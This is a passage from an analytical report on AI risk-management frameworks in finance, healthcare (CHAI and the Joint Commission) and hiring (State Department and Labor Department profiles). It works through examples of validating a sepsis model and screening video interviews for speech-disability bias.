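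The FS AI RMF does not solve these technical problems, but its objectives direct more of the lender's attention to the contract, the model's behaviour in use, and the people who supervise the model. The right-hand column is illustrative.

| Objective | Subject | What this lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1.1 | Evaluating and selecting suppliers | Reject any supplier that will not allow testing before purchase |
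| Govern 6.2.3 | Service agreements with suppliers | Require 90 days' notice before the supplier changes or retires the model |
| Govern 3.2.1 | Human supervision of AI | Have an underwriter check each rejection against the documents before it goes out |
| Measure 2.4.1 | Monitoring performance in use | Rerun the same 500 applications every week and investigate if the ratings shift |
| Manage 3.1.5 | Monitoring third-party risks and contracts | Check that the supplier has given notice of every change that the weekly test detects |
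| Manage 4.1.6 | Responding to incidents | Stop automated ratings, return to the scorecard and review affected rejections |

The weekly test is particularly useful because the lender can run it without the supplier's help. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the framework also includes bias testing, rights to audit suppliers, and explainability requirements that depend on a system's risk. To test for bias, the lender could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the owner's name and count how often the ratings differ.

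But CRI's objectives let each firm set its own passing thresholds, much as NIST lets it set its own risk tolerance. The lender still has to decide whether it is acceptable for 8% of decisions to depend partly on chance. A good contract also doesn't establish that the model can predict defaults. A lender could do everything in the table and still have a worse model than its old scorecard.

The lender would be better off giving the model a smaller job. It could have the model read the bank statements and pull out monthly income and existing debts, then put those figures into the scorecard. The lender could check the figures against the documents on the same day, without waiting a year for defaults. If the model read an income of $6,400 as $4,600, an underwriter could see the mistake. The scorecard would still make the prediction, so the lender could validate that part as before and calculate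 the reasons for a rejection.

This arrangement also fits the OCC framework's principle that risk depends on the consequences and on how much authority a system has. The lender gives up any useful information the model might have extracted from the business plan, but this seems a reasonable trade-off given how hard it is to test how well the model does that.

### Whether the objectives can be audited

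Supporters say the framework makes NIST's outcomes practical. The industry's coordinating council calls it "an operationalization" of the AI RMF, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

Lowenstein Sandler notes that bank examiners already work from spreadsheets of expected controls, and ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The firm expects examiners to treat AI the same way, and thinks the 230 objectives suit this kind of examination. It advises banks to have system logs ready, because a written policy alone will be weak evidence.

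The framework makes an auditor's job easier. NIST's Govern 6.1 covers policies on the risks of using other companies' AI, but an auditor working from it alone would have to decide what a good policy includes. With the framework's Govern 6.1.1, the auditor can ask for a lender's criteria for selecting suppliers and its research on the one it chose. But the audit would show only that the lender had criteria and followed them, not whether the criteria were adequate.

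Lowenstein Sandler's prediction about examiners has so far not come true at the OCC, which organised its own framework into 16 components, including testing, supplier risk and documentation. A bank that has worked through the 230 objectives will have many of the records an examiner might want, but it may have to rearrange them. The firm also expects state regulators to look to the 230-objective framework for good practice, and they could still adopt it more directly.

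The framework is arguably too much work for small firms. FTI, which sells advice to financial firms, says it takes a lot of work and involves the legal, technology and personnel departments as well as the board. If each objective took two working days, one person would need about two years to complete all 230.

The framework's stages depend on how a firm uses AI, whatever its size. The Treasury says the framework can scale to firms of different sizes, and a firm at the Initial stage has only 21 objectives. But a firm is placed in the Embedded stage if even one of that stage's statements applies to it. A credit union with 40 employees that buys one AI system to approve loans has put AI into its most critical function, so it would probably face the same 230 objectives as a multinational bank.

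This is partly fair, because an unfair rejection hurts an applicant just as much when the lender is small. The credit union can also use simpler controls than a large bank, such as a monthly review by one manager instead of a department. But it would still have to read and answer every objective, including those meant for firms that use AI in every department. CRI could reduce this work by assigning a stage to each use of AI, so that the credit union could apply the full list to its loan system and a short one to a meeting note-taking tool. The OCC already tells examiners to tailor their work to the importance of each use and the size of the bank.

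A more serious worry is that firms will treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Firms assess their own stage, and because the answers are partly subjective, a firm that wants less work can call itself Minimal and drop 67 objectives. FTI warns that a firm that underestimates its stage will lack controls it needs. The reference guide also makes copying easy, because a hurried compliance officer can take an example control from it and file the matching evidence. CRI's caveat that firms should judge the examples for themselves is sound, but the people most tempted to copy the examples are also the most tempted to ignore it.

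Suppliers have also started mapping their own products to the framework. Ripple Treasury, which sells software for managing companies' cash, has a guide that matches its AI features to the framework's four functions "control-by-control". The guide can save a customer time, but it is the seller's description of its own product. Under Govern 6.1.1, the customer should treat the guide as a starting point and test the product.

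Evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work gives some protection against box-ticking. For example, an auditor can rerun a sample of the lender's weekly ratings of the same 500 applications and compare the results, but cannot do that with a signed statement that somebody has monitored the model.

The remaining objection is that the industry wrote its own rules. CRI's members are financial firms and their trade associations, and KPMG's account of the contributors mentions public agencies but no consumer groups. The Treasury wanted faster adoption. None of the participants had a strong reason to argue that lenders should not use some kinds of AI in credit decisions at all.

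In CRI's defence, bank staff know where AI is in use and which controls work, and NIST was involved throughout. The framework also draws on outside sources, including the EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidelines for financial firms. It is voluntary, so regulators can still ask for more. This defence is good for conventional credit models, which the regulators' own guidance covers, but weaker for generative AI, because the same regulators have left the choice of controls to the banks.

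## Healthcare assurance frameworks

Assurance is evidence that lets someone other than a system's developer rely on the system. A hospital that buys an AI tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually can't see the data behind the model, so it needs some reason to believe the supplier's accuracy figures.

Risk management within an organisation means deciding what to do with the risks it finds. A supplier can do this well and still give a hospital no assurance, if it doesn't share its test results or nobody independent has checked them. The financial framework mainly helps a firm organise its own safeguards, whereas the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body, has spent several years trying to get usable evidence from suppliers to hospitals.

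### The Blueprint of 2023

CHAI is a non-profit with more than 3,000 members, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. Its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) came out on 4 April, about ten weeks after the AI RMF. As a reason for concern, CHAI cited a review of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, all of which had a high or unclear risk of bias.

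CHAI deliberately followed NIST's definitions of trustworthy AI and extended them to healthcare:

| AI RMF characteristic | Heading in the Blueprint | What CHAI adds for healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Useful | The tool must also be testable, usable by staff and beneficial to patients |
| Safe | Safe | Patients should do no worse than under existing care |
| Accountable and transparent | Same | Developers disclose the intended use, the training data and the confidence of each output |
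| Explainable and interpretable | Same | Doctors can question a result for one patient and learn from it for the next |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Same | Hospitals watch for groups with too little data to test the tool on |
| Secure and resilient | Same | The tool fails gracefully, because clinical systems have to stay available |
| Privacy-enhanced | Same | Existing health privacy law applies |

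The most important change is the term "useful". An accurate sepsis warning is not useful if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment.

The Blueprint is only partly a profile of the AI RMF. It interprets the seven characteristics but does not go through or rank the subcategories. Its discussion of monitoring does cover switching off a system (Manage 2.4). It recommends deciding in advance how to respond to bad results, and the options include shutting the tool down and stepping back from it temporarily.

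### The assurance guide and the model card

In June 2024 CHAI published a draft assurance guide and a set of checklists for 60 days of public comment, as HealthManagement.org reported in *Coalition for Health AI Releases Draft Framework for Responsible Healthcare AI*. CHAI's current Responsible AI Guide covers six stages of a tool's development and use: defining the problem, designing the system, engineering it, assessing it, piloting it, and deploying and monitoring it.

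The assessment stage matters most for assurance. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck for small clinics, includes two tests at this stage: local validation of the tool's performance, "when applicable", and a silent evaluation, in which the tool runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. The clinic can then compare that output with what happened to the patients.

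CHAI's Applied Model Card is a standard form on which a supplier describes its tool, including known risks, biases and limitations. The Blueprint compares such cards to nutrition labels. CHAI keeps a public registry of completed cards, so a hospital can compare tools before contacting suppliers. Because suppliers fill in the cards themselves, a card gives the hospital a clear statement of the supplier's claims but little assurance that they are true until somebody checks the figures.

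The federal government had its own model card requirement in the certification rules for health record software. ONC, the office in charge, proposed removing it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC has since completed the rule, which its *HTI-5 Final Rule* page describes as cutting developers' compliance costs. Hospitals would need to check the final text to know whether certified software must still come with a model card.

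### What became of the assurance laboratories

In its Blueprint, CHAI proposed a network of independent laboratories that would evaluate tools and processes submitted by developers and health systems. It also wanted places to test tools safely, template contracts, and a registry where patients could look up the AI in use at their own hospital. Large medical centres might manage without this help, but CHAI was more concerned about small and rural hospitals. It proposed an advisory service so that patients' access to trustworthy AI would not depend on where they live.

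By October 2025 CHAI had certified two laboratories, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. That month the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publicly rejected the scheme and ruled out taxpayer funding for it. CHAI also has a certification process for companies that sell testing services. These services are not part of any formal government regulatory process, according to a press release in the National Law Review, *Pacific AI Joins Forces with the Coalition of Health AI*. A hospital can still pay for an independent evaluation, but the national network has not formed.

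### The Joint Commission guidance

CHAI had more success with the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits US hospitals. In June 2025, the two announced a partnership intended to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). They released their first guidance on 17 September (CHAI, 2025).

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is for organisations that use AI, and does not cover how developers should build it. It applies to scheduling and billing tools as well as clinical ones. The Joint Commission reviewed several frameworks beforehand, including the AI RMF. The guidance has seven elements but does not cite AI RMF subcategories, so the right-hand column gives only the nearest matches.

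| Element | What the organisation should do | Nearest AI RMF outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and governance | Put people with suitable expertise in charge, and keep the board informed of uses, results and possible harm | Govern 2.1, Govern 2.3 |
| 2. Patient privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data, tell them when AI directly affects their care, and get consent where relevant | Measure 2.8, Measure 2.10 |
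| 3. Data security and use | Encrypt data, limit access, and restrict by contract what suppliers may do with exported data | Measure 2.7, Measure 2.10 |
| 4. Quality monitoring | Ask how the supplier tested the tool, then test and monitor it locally | Measure 2.4, Measure 2.5 |
| 5. Voluntary, blinded reporting | Report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons | Manage 4.3 |
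| 6. Risk and bias assessment | Find out whether the training data and tests fit the organisation's own patients | Measure 2.11 |
| 7. Education and training | Teach staff how to use each tool and what its limits are | Govern 2.2 |

The fourth element comes closest to assurance. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask whether the supplier will tune or validate it on a sample representative of the setting where staff will use it. After buying it, the hospital should check the tool more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it only does paperwork. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want suppliers to tell hospitals about model updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check.

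The fifth element, reporting, deals with failures too rare for one hospital to recognise. If a tool gives one dangerous recommendation a year at each of 50 hospitals, each hospital may treat its case as a fluke, but someone who sees all 50 reports can find the pattern. The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they think regulation could hold back innovation. But busy hospitals may not report, and those with the weakest monitoring will have the least to send.

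The guidance gives few numbers. It does not specify how many patients a local test needs or how accurate a tool must be, and it often uses qualifications such as "when possible" and "as appropriate". Joint Commission and CHAI described it as an initial, high-level document and promised more detail in later playbooks.

### The playbooks and certification of 2026

CHAI released those playbooks on 27 May 2026. The eight playbooks cover policy, organisational structures, resources, the AI lifecycle, risk assessment, data, suppliers, and training. More than 150 people contributed. CHAI (2026) describes the contents as baseline controls with examples and tools, which each organisation should interpret for its own circumstances. The lifecycle playbook covers clinicians' ability to override a tool and criteria for retiring it, so it deals with much of Manage 2.4. The risk playbook links to the AI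 RMF.

Staff use CHAI's risk categorisation tool, which accompanies the playbooks, to rate a system's risk as low, medium or high on a series of "modifiers". A sepsis warning that a doctor weighs with other evidence is rated high risk for closeness to the patient. It is also rated high risk for data transparency if the supplier does not share its training data, but low risk for human involvement if a clinician always reviews the warnings before acting. That low rating could give false comfort, because a clinician can catch false alarms by reviewing warnings, but gets no warning when the model misses a case.

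The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organisations the following Monday. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Organisations can apply without being accredited. An executive at Baptist Health describes the certification as long awaited in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. One health network, Hackensack Meridian Health, had earned the certification by the end of July, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

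Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this certificate covers the organisation and not its AI products, so it does not show that a hospital's sepsis model works.

### Cybersecurity and medical devices

An accurate AI tool can still be easy to attack, and the health sector has separate guidance on AI security. In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which the industry works with government to protect health infrastructure, previewed a series of AI cybersecurity guides. It divided the work into staff education, cyber defence, governance, secure design of medical devices, and suppliers. CHAI later set up its own group on the threat from the most capable AI models. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* that the group plans playbooks on defending against these models and on using them.

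The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding authority over software that is a medical device, which broadly means that its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that only schedules appointments is outside this authority. So is some software that advises clinicians, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, provided it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
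- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

A program that finds tumours in scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A sepsis model that shows a nurse a score and an alarm without giving reasons will have trouble meeting the last condition. FDA authorisation assures a hospital that a regulator has reviewed evidence about the product. The hospital still must check how the product performs on its own wards, and the Joint Commission and CHAI warn that even approved tools can disrupt established work and lead to errors.

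### A sepsis model that fails at the second hospital

A sepsis model can work well at the hospital where its developers tested it and poorly at a second hospital that buys it, even though the software is identical and has no bug. Suppose the first hospital measures lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, in every emergency patient, but the second measures it only when a doctor already suspects sepsis. At the second hospital, the model lacks its most useful input until after the doctor suspects sepsis, so its warnings come late or not at all.

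The best-known study of this kind of failure is Wong and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). An external validation tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. Wong and colleagues examined a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes with their own determination of who had sepsis.

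They measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest using the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the result in Michigan was 0.63.

| Result at an alert threshold of 6 | Number of stays |
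|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis. It also helped less than the 843 suggests, because it picked up only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. This is what CHAI's "beneficial" heading is meant to cover. (The figures are for one hospital system and an old version of the model, which Epic revised in 2022.)

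Quality monitoring, the fourth element of the Joint Commission guidance, would have caught this failure if the hospital had followed it seriously. The relevant step is local validation, and CHAI's silent evaluation is the safest way to do it because no patient's care depends on the result. The bias element could also help, but only if the model did worse for some groups than others.

A large hospital could find out fairly quickly whether a sepsis model performs as well as its supplier says. If the hospital has 400 sepsis cases a year, a three-month silent evaluation will include about 100. A model said to catch 80% of cases should catch about 80 of them, and catching only 33 would be strong evidence that it performs worse than claimed.

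A small hospital may have only 15 cases in the same three months. If the model catches ten, the staff can conclude little, since a model that truly catches 80% would catch ten or fewer about one time in six. The hospital could run the test for a year or pool its results with similar hospitals. The hospitals least able to run a convincing test alone are also the least able to pay for one, which is the best practical argument for something like CHAI's laboratories.

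The test also needs a passing mark, which the guidance leaves the hospital to set. For example, the hospital might decide in advance to use the model only if it catches at least 70% of cases, with no more than four false alerts for each correct one. The Michigan results would have failed both criteria. Without a passing mark, a hospital could run the test, record a poor result, and keep using the model.

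Voluntary reporting is less likely to reveal the problem, because when a model fails to warn about a patient, staff see an ordinary case of sepsis caught late and may not think of it as an AI failure.

### Should an industry coalition write the rules?

The federal health department objects mainly to who benefits from CHAI. In the Washington Examiner op-ed *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary argued that large technology companies and hospital systems had built CHAI, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration had tried to give it a regulator's role. They promised that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the op-ed on 8 October 2025 and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

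Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that O'Neill also told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit work for analysis by competitors or people entangled with them. This is a fair point about laboratories, because a start-up with a new sepsis model has good reason to worry if the laboratory belongs to a hospital system that sells its own sepsis model.

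CHAI replied that it has no regulatory mission or role. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, describes its work as developing frameworks and best practices that reflect its members' consensus. Membership is open to anyone and includes start-ups and patient groups. CHAI can also argue that hospital staff know things about sepsis alerts that officials don't. Federal agencies, including the FDA, had observed the work on the Blueprint.

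Both sides have overstated their case somewhat. CHAI could not stop a company from selling a product, and the 2026 certification does not cover products. But the defence that participation is voluntary is weaker now that the playbooks can lead to a certificate from the body that accredits hospitals. If enough hospitals want the certificate, start-ups will have to answer CHAI's questions to sell to them, even if no law requires it.

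HHS has been more interested in speeding up adoption than in replacing CHAI's scheme. In December 2025, it asked the public how it could accelerate the use of AI in clinical care (HHS, 2025). *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) covers officials' discussion of the responses in June 2026, which included requests for help with governance and evaluating tools. Several respondents wanted model cards and shared benchmarking resources, according to the National Law Review, while ONC was proposing to drop its model card requirement. By September, clinical AI was a top priority for the agency that runs Medicare, and Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, found that questions about evidence, safety and human oversight were still open.

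It would make sense for different organisations to write the tests and run them. An industry coalition is well placed to design a test for a sepsis model, provided that it publishes the method and outsiders can criticise it. The people who run the test should have no stake in the product or its rivals. HHS was right to worry about such conflicts of interest, but refusing to fund laboratories does not produce independent testers. Meanwhile, hospitals depend largely on suppliers' own figures and whatever tests they can afford.

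Some states are setting up sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for trying out healthcare AI. In Hughes (2026), *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, published on 2 December, Anderson argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work. He sees the sandboxes as a possible source of that evidence.

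## Federal profiles for human rights and for inclusive hiring

Two federal documents from 2024 organise the AI RMF around the people an AI system affects rather than an industry. The State Department wrote one on human rights, and a partnership that the Labor Department funds produced one on hiring people with disabilities.

An organisation and the people it affects can rank the same risk differently. When an employer's software wrongly rejects a good candidate, the employer hires somebody else and may never notice the mistake, but the candidate misses out on the job. An employer that ranks risks by the harm to itself will rank this one low.

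Starting from the people affected also changes who decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI RMF already covers harm to people, but it lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance. A company can't accept discrimination on a candidate's behalf in the way it can accept a financial loss of its own.

### Human rights due diligence

The State Department based its profile partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, governments have to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. Companies should do this through human rights due diligence, which means finding out how their activities harm or could harm people, acting on what they find, checking whether their actions worked, and telling the public what they did. They should also offer a remedy to anyone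 they have harmed.

This is a form of risk management, and most of it fits easily into Map, Measure and Manage. The main difference is how a company decides what to do first. Under the UN principles, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to put right. Under Manage 1.2, the AI RMF outcome on priorities, the company also considers likelihood and available resources, so it could more easily justify postponing an expensive fix for a small group.

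Due diligence also covers harm that a company did not cause alone. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) describes sorting a company's actions by how closely the company is connected to the harm and how much leverage it has. An employer that buys an interview tool didn't build the tool, but did choose to use it on applicants. The employer also has some leverage over the supplier because it can refuse to renew the contract.

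### What the State Department added

The State Department published its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on 25 July 2024. It is a voluntary, cross-sectoral profile for governments, companies and civil society groups. It covers everyone's rights, because human rights do not depend on being a customer, user or citizen. The department gives most attention to privacy, equal protection, and freedom of expression, assembly and association, but describes these as examples.

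The recommended actions cite 31 of the 72 AI RMF subcategories and do not rank them. Under Govern, the department recommends a public policy on AI and human rights (Govern 4.1) and due diligence as part of ordinary risk management (Govern 1.4). It also recommends that organisations consider rights when they buy data or AI (Govern 6.1).

The additions under Map are the most demanding. Organisations should consult the people a system could affect before designing it and at regular intervals afterwards (Map 1.2). They should give the system a specific, finite purpose and show that it does the job better, on balance, than alternatives with less risk to human rights. Those alternatives include not using AI. A company that follows this advice might decide not to buy a tool, an option that rarely comes up in guidance on how to use AI well.

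Under Measure, organisations should choose metrics that capture errors and effects for individuals, groups and society (Measure 1.1). People who did not build the system and people it affects should help to assess it (Measure 1.3). Under Manage, the remaining risks should not include "undue" risks to human rights (Manage 1.3), but the department doesn't define "undue".

Manage 4.1 shows the difference from the base framework most clearly. Under NIST's outcome, an organisation carries out a plan for monitoring a system in use. The plan includes ways to collect and evaluate input from users and others, appeal or override the system's output, retire the system, respond to and recover from incidents, and manage changes. The State Department adds that organisations should set up redress mechanisms and an office that users can contact for a remedy if the system has harmed their rights. It also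 says governments should make sure people can seek a remedy in court or by other means.

This makes the appeal process a remedy for the person affected. An employer could satisfy NIST's wording by letting its own recruiters override a score, whereas the State Department wants rejected applicants to be able to appeal. The department's word "users" is unfortunate, because the tool's user is usually the recruiter. An employer should read it to include applicants.

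The profile has no action under Manage 2.4, the outcome on switching off a system, but it partly covers the subject under Govern 1.7. There it recommends that procedures for retiring AI should cover cases where feedback shows that a system is affecting rights or safety unacceptably. This gives an employer a reason to act on complaints, but the profile sets no number that should trigger a shutdown.

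Critics disagreed about whether the department was too timid or too negative. Wells (2024), in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, thought the profile read as if the United States did not want to lead on AI and human rights. Before publication, Castro, in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*, had urged officials to consider what would be lost by not using AI. The department partly did so by advising organisations to consider benefits as well as harms, and by noting that AI can help to find forced labour or reduce bias in human decisions.

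### The hiring framework

The AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, which the Department of Labor announced on 24 September 2024, is the closest federal document to the hiring profile that NIST gave as an example. The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT) and the department's disability office wrote it in collaboration with NIST and based it on the AI RMF. Its main audience is employers that use AI hiring tools.

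They also held listening sessions with more than 50 people, including disability advocates, developers and employers, according to NILG's *Navigating Inclusion* (2024), the slides for a webinar with federal contractors. Employers can take up the ten focus areas in any order. The middle column below draws on two law-firm summaries: *U.S. Department of Labor Publishes New "AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework"* (Forman, Glasser and Green, 2024) and *Labor Department Provides Employers with New 10-Step Roadmap* (Fisher Phillips). The right-hand column gives the nearest matches by subject.

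| Focus area | What an employer should do | Nearest AI RMF outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify legal requirements | Find out which discrimination, accessibility and privacy laws apply | Govern 1.1 |
| 2. Establish staff roles | Assign responsibilities, train staff and seek the views of people with disabilities | Govern 2.1, Govern 2.2 |
| 3. Inventory technology | List each tool with its purpose, accessibility status and risk classification | Govern 1.6 |
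| 4. Work with vendors | Question suppliers about bias and accessibility | Govern 6.1 |
| 5. Assess impacts | Compare risks with benefits, and check the effects on protected groups | Map 5.1, Measure 2.11 |
| 6. Provide accommodations | Let applicants ask for a different process, and respond promptly | None close |
| 7. Use explainable AI | Find out how the tool produces its output, and tell applicants in plain language how it is used | Measure 2.8, Measure 2.9 |
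| 8. Ensure human oversight | Decide when staff may use the tool, and train them to interpret its output | Map 3.5, Govern 3.2 |
| 9. Manage incidents | Define an incident, and plan what to do if the tool becomes too risky | Manage 2.4, Manage 4.3 |
| 10. Monitor regularly | Check how the tool performs and whether accommodations work | Measure 2.4 |

Accommodations are the largest addition. An accommodation is a change that lets a person with a disability compete for a job on equal terms, such as providing written questions to someone who is deaf. Most AI RMF outcomes concern the system, but an accommodation can leave the system unchanged and let one person avoid it.

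Fisher Phillips expected this focus area to be somewhat controversial because PEAT recommends a process for any job seeker who is uncomfortable with AI. The firm noted in 2024 that no federal or state law explicitly gave applicants an automatic right to opt out, though disability law could require an accommodation in a particular case.

PEAT also gives employers questions to ask suppliers of hiring tools. As Forman and colleagues summarise them, the questions cover how the supplier dealt with unlawful bias, whether it built an accessible interface, and whether it can provide materials in other formats. The answers could also matter in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about screening software, a federal court is considering whether a supplier can be liable as an employer's "agent".

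Kelley, Wang and O'Brien (2024), who are employers' lawyers, point out in *DOL Issues "AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework" Through Non-Governmental Organization* that no employers attended the 2023 meeting that began the work. Employers took part in later group sessions but could not comment directly on the draft. The lawyers also object that PEAT relies heavily on outside audits, although no agreed standard exists for auditing AI, let alone for auditing it for disability discrimination. This is a serious weakness, because a supplier could truthfully advertise an independent audit even if the auditor had never tested the tool on a speaker with a disability.

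### A video interview with a speech disability

Suppose an employer uses recorded video interviews to screen 1,000 applicants for a customer support job. The tool plays each question, transcribes the answer and scores the transcript. Anyone who scores below a cutoff gets a rejection email. One applicant has cerebral palsy and speaks slowly, with slurred consonants. The applicant is well qualified and gives good answers, but the tool gets about half the words wrong and scores the transcript as rambling.

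In a similar, real complaint from March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) acted for D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at the software company Intuit. ACLU (2025) alleges that Intuit rejected her after an automated interview on a HireVue platform that was unlikely to recognise her speech accurately. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* describes a system that transcribes answers and then analyses the transcript. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint cites research in which speech recognition performed "ten times worse" for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and got roughly every other word wrong. HireVue has denied the allegations. The research does not cover every speech disability, and results could be quite different for someone who stammers.

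In the invented case, 20 of the 1,000 applicants have a speech disability, and half of each group is qualified. The employer allows the tool to get at most 8% of words wrong and to reject at most 12% of qualified applicants.

| | No speech disability | Speech disability | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Words transcribed wrongly | 5% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qualified applicants | 490 | 10 | 500 |
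| Qualified applicants rejected | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 60% | 11% |

The tool passes both tests. It would still pass if it rejected all ten qualified applicants with a speech disability, because the group is too small to move the average much. That would make 59 wrongful rejections out of 500, or 11.8%.

The average also gives the supplier little reason to fix the problem. Preventing five wrongful rejections lowers the overall rate from 11% to 10%, whichever group the five people belong to. Rejections among the 490 are probably easier to prevent, because the supplier has far more recordings of speech like theirs.

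An employer following the State Department profile would have to look at the 60% as well as the 11%, because the profile's Measure 1.1 covers errors for individuals and groups. The employer would also have to consider groups when estimating the likelihood of harm. Six wrongful rejections among 500 qualified applicants is a likelihood of 1.2%, but the likelihood is 60% for a qualified applicant with a speech disability. The profile does not give a maximum gap between groups, so the employer would have to set one.

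In practice, the employer wouldn't have this table, because it never learns which rejected applicants were qualified, and many people don't disclose a disability when applying for a job. Before buying the tool, it could instead commission a test in which speakers with and without speech disabilities record the same 50 scripted answers. Any consistent difference in scores would then come from the speech and not the content. The tester should report results for stammering, deaf accents and slurred speech separately, because an average across all three could hide a failure for one of them.

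The State Department's advice to compare alternatives would be useful here too. Human interviewers may also mark down people who are hard to understand, so the employer should have some of them score the same recordings. If the job can be done mostly by email, written answers might be a better test than either.

Under the hiring framework, the employer would question the supplier, but its questions would need to be more specific than PEAT's samples. A supplier whose interface has captions, large buttons and full keyboard control could truthfully say it is accessible, even if the software can't understand the applicant's speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025), D.K. alleges in the Intuit complaint both that some spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles and that the tool transcribed her speech badly. A supplier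 could also easily answer the question about bias with test results for race and sex alone. The employer should ask for transcription errors and scores for each kind of speech disability, and treat a lack of testing as a reason not to let the tool reject anyone.

The employer should then tell applicants, before they record anything, that software will transcribe and score their answers, and explain how to ask for an alternative. The applicant with cerebral palsy could choose a live interview or typed answers. The employer should preferably offer everybody this choice without asking for a reason, so that nobody has to reveal a disability to get a fair interview. If 40 people chose a 30-minute live interview, the interviews would take 20 hours of staff time.

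Human oversight would help only if a person reviewed the rejections. A recruiter who looks only at the top 50 scores will never see the applicant's interview, and one who reads the garbled transcript may also reject the applicant, so the reviewer has to watch the recording. A simple rule would be to send every interview with low transcription confidence to a person, though the software can also assign high confidence to words it has transcribed wrongly.

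If the applicant is rejected anyway, the two documents work well together. The State Department profile provides for a remedy, such as a new interview before the employer fills the post. The hiring framework treats the failure as an incident, so the employer should check whether it affected other applicants and, if so, stop using the scores.

Hiring tools can also be unfair for reasons other than poor transcription. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Such a test could be accurate and still be unfair if the job doesn't require the ability it measures, so the State Department's question about purpose matters more here than any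 error rate.

### The status of both documents

The State Department profile was still on the department's main website in mid-January 2025. By September it had moved to the archive for 2021 to 2025, under a notice that the department does not update the content. The move alone doesn't show that officials rejected the profile, because the notice covers the whole archive and the department also archived the websites of earlier administrations. NIST featured the profile near the top of its AI RMF page in January 2025 but had removed it by June 2026.

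Anyone can still use the archived copy, and its references match version 1.0 of the AI RMF. One reference is to Govern 3.1, which may be dropped when references to diversity, equity and inclusion are removed from the framework.

The hiring framework's status is less clear. The Labor Department's announcement now has a banner warning that information in some releases may be out of date or not reflect current policy. No withdrawal notice had surfaced by early December 2026, and Digital Government Hub's *AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework* page still lists the framework as a resource for public agencies.

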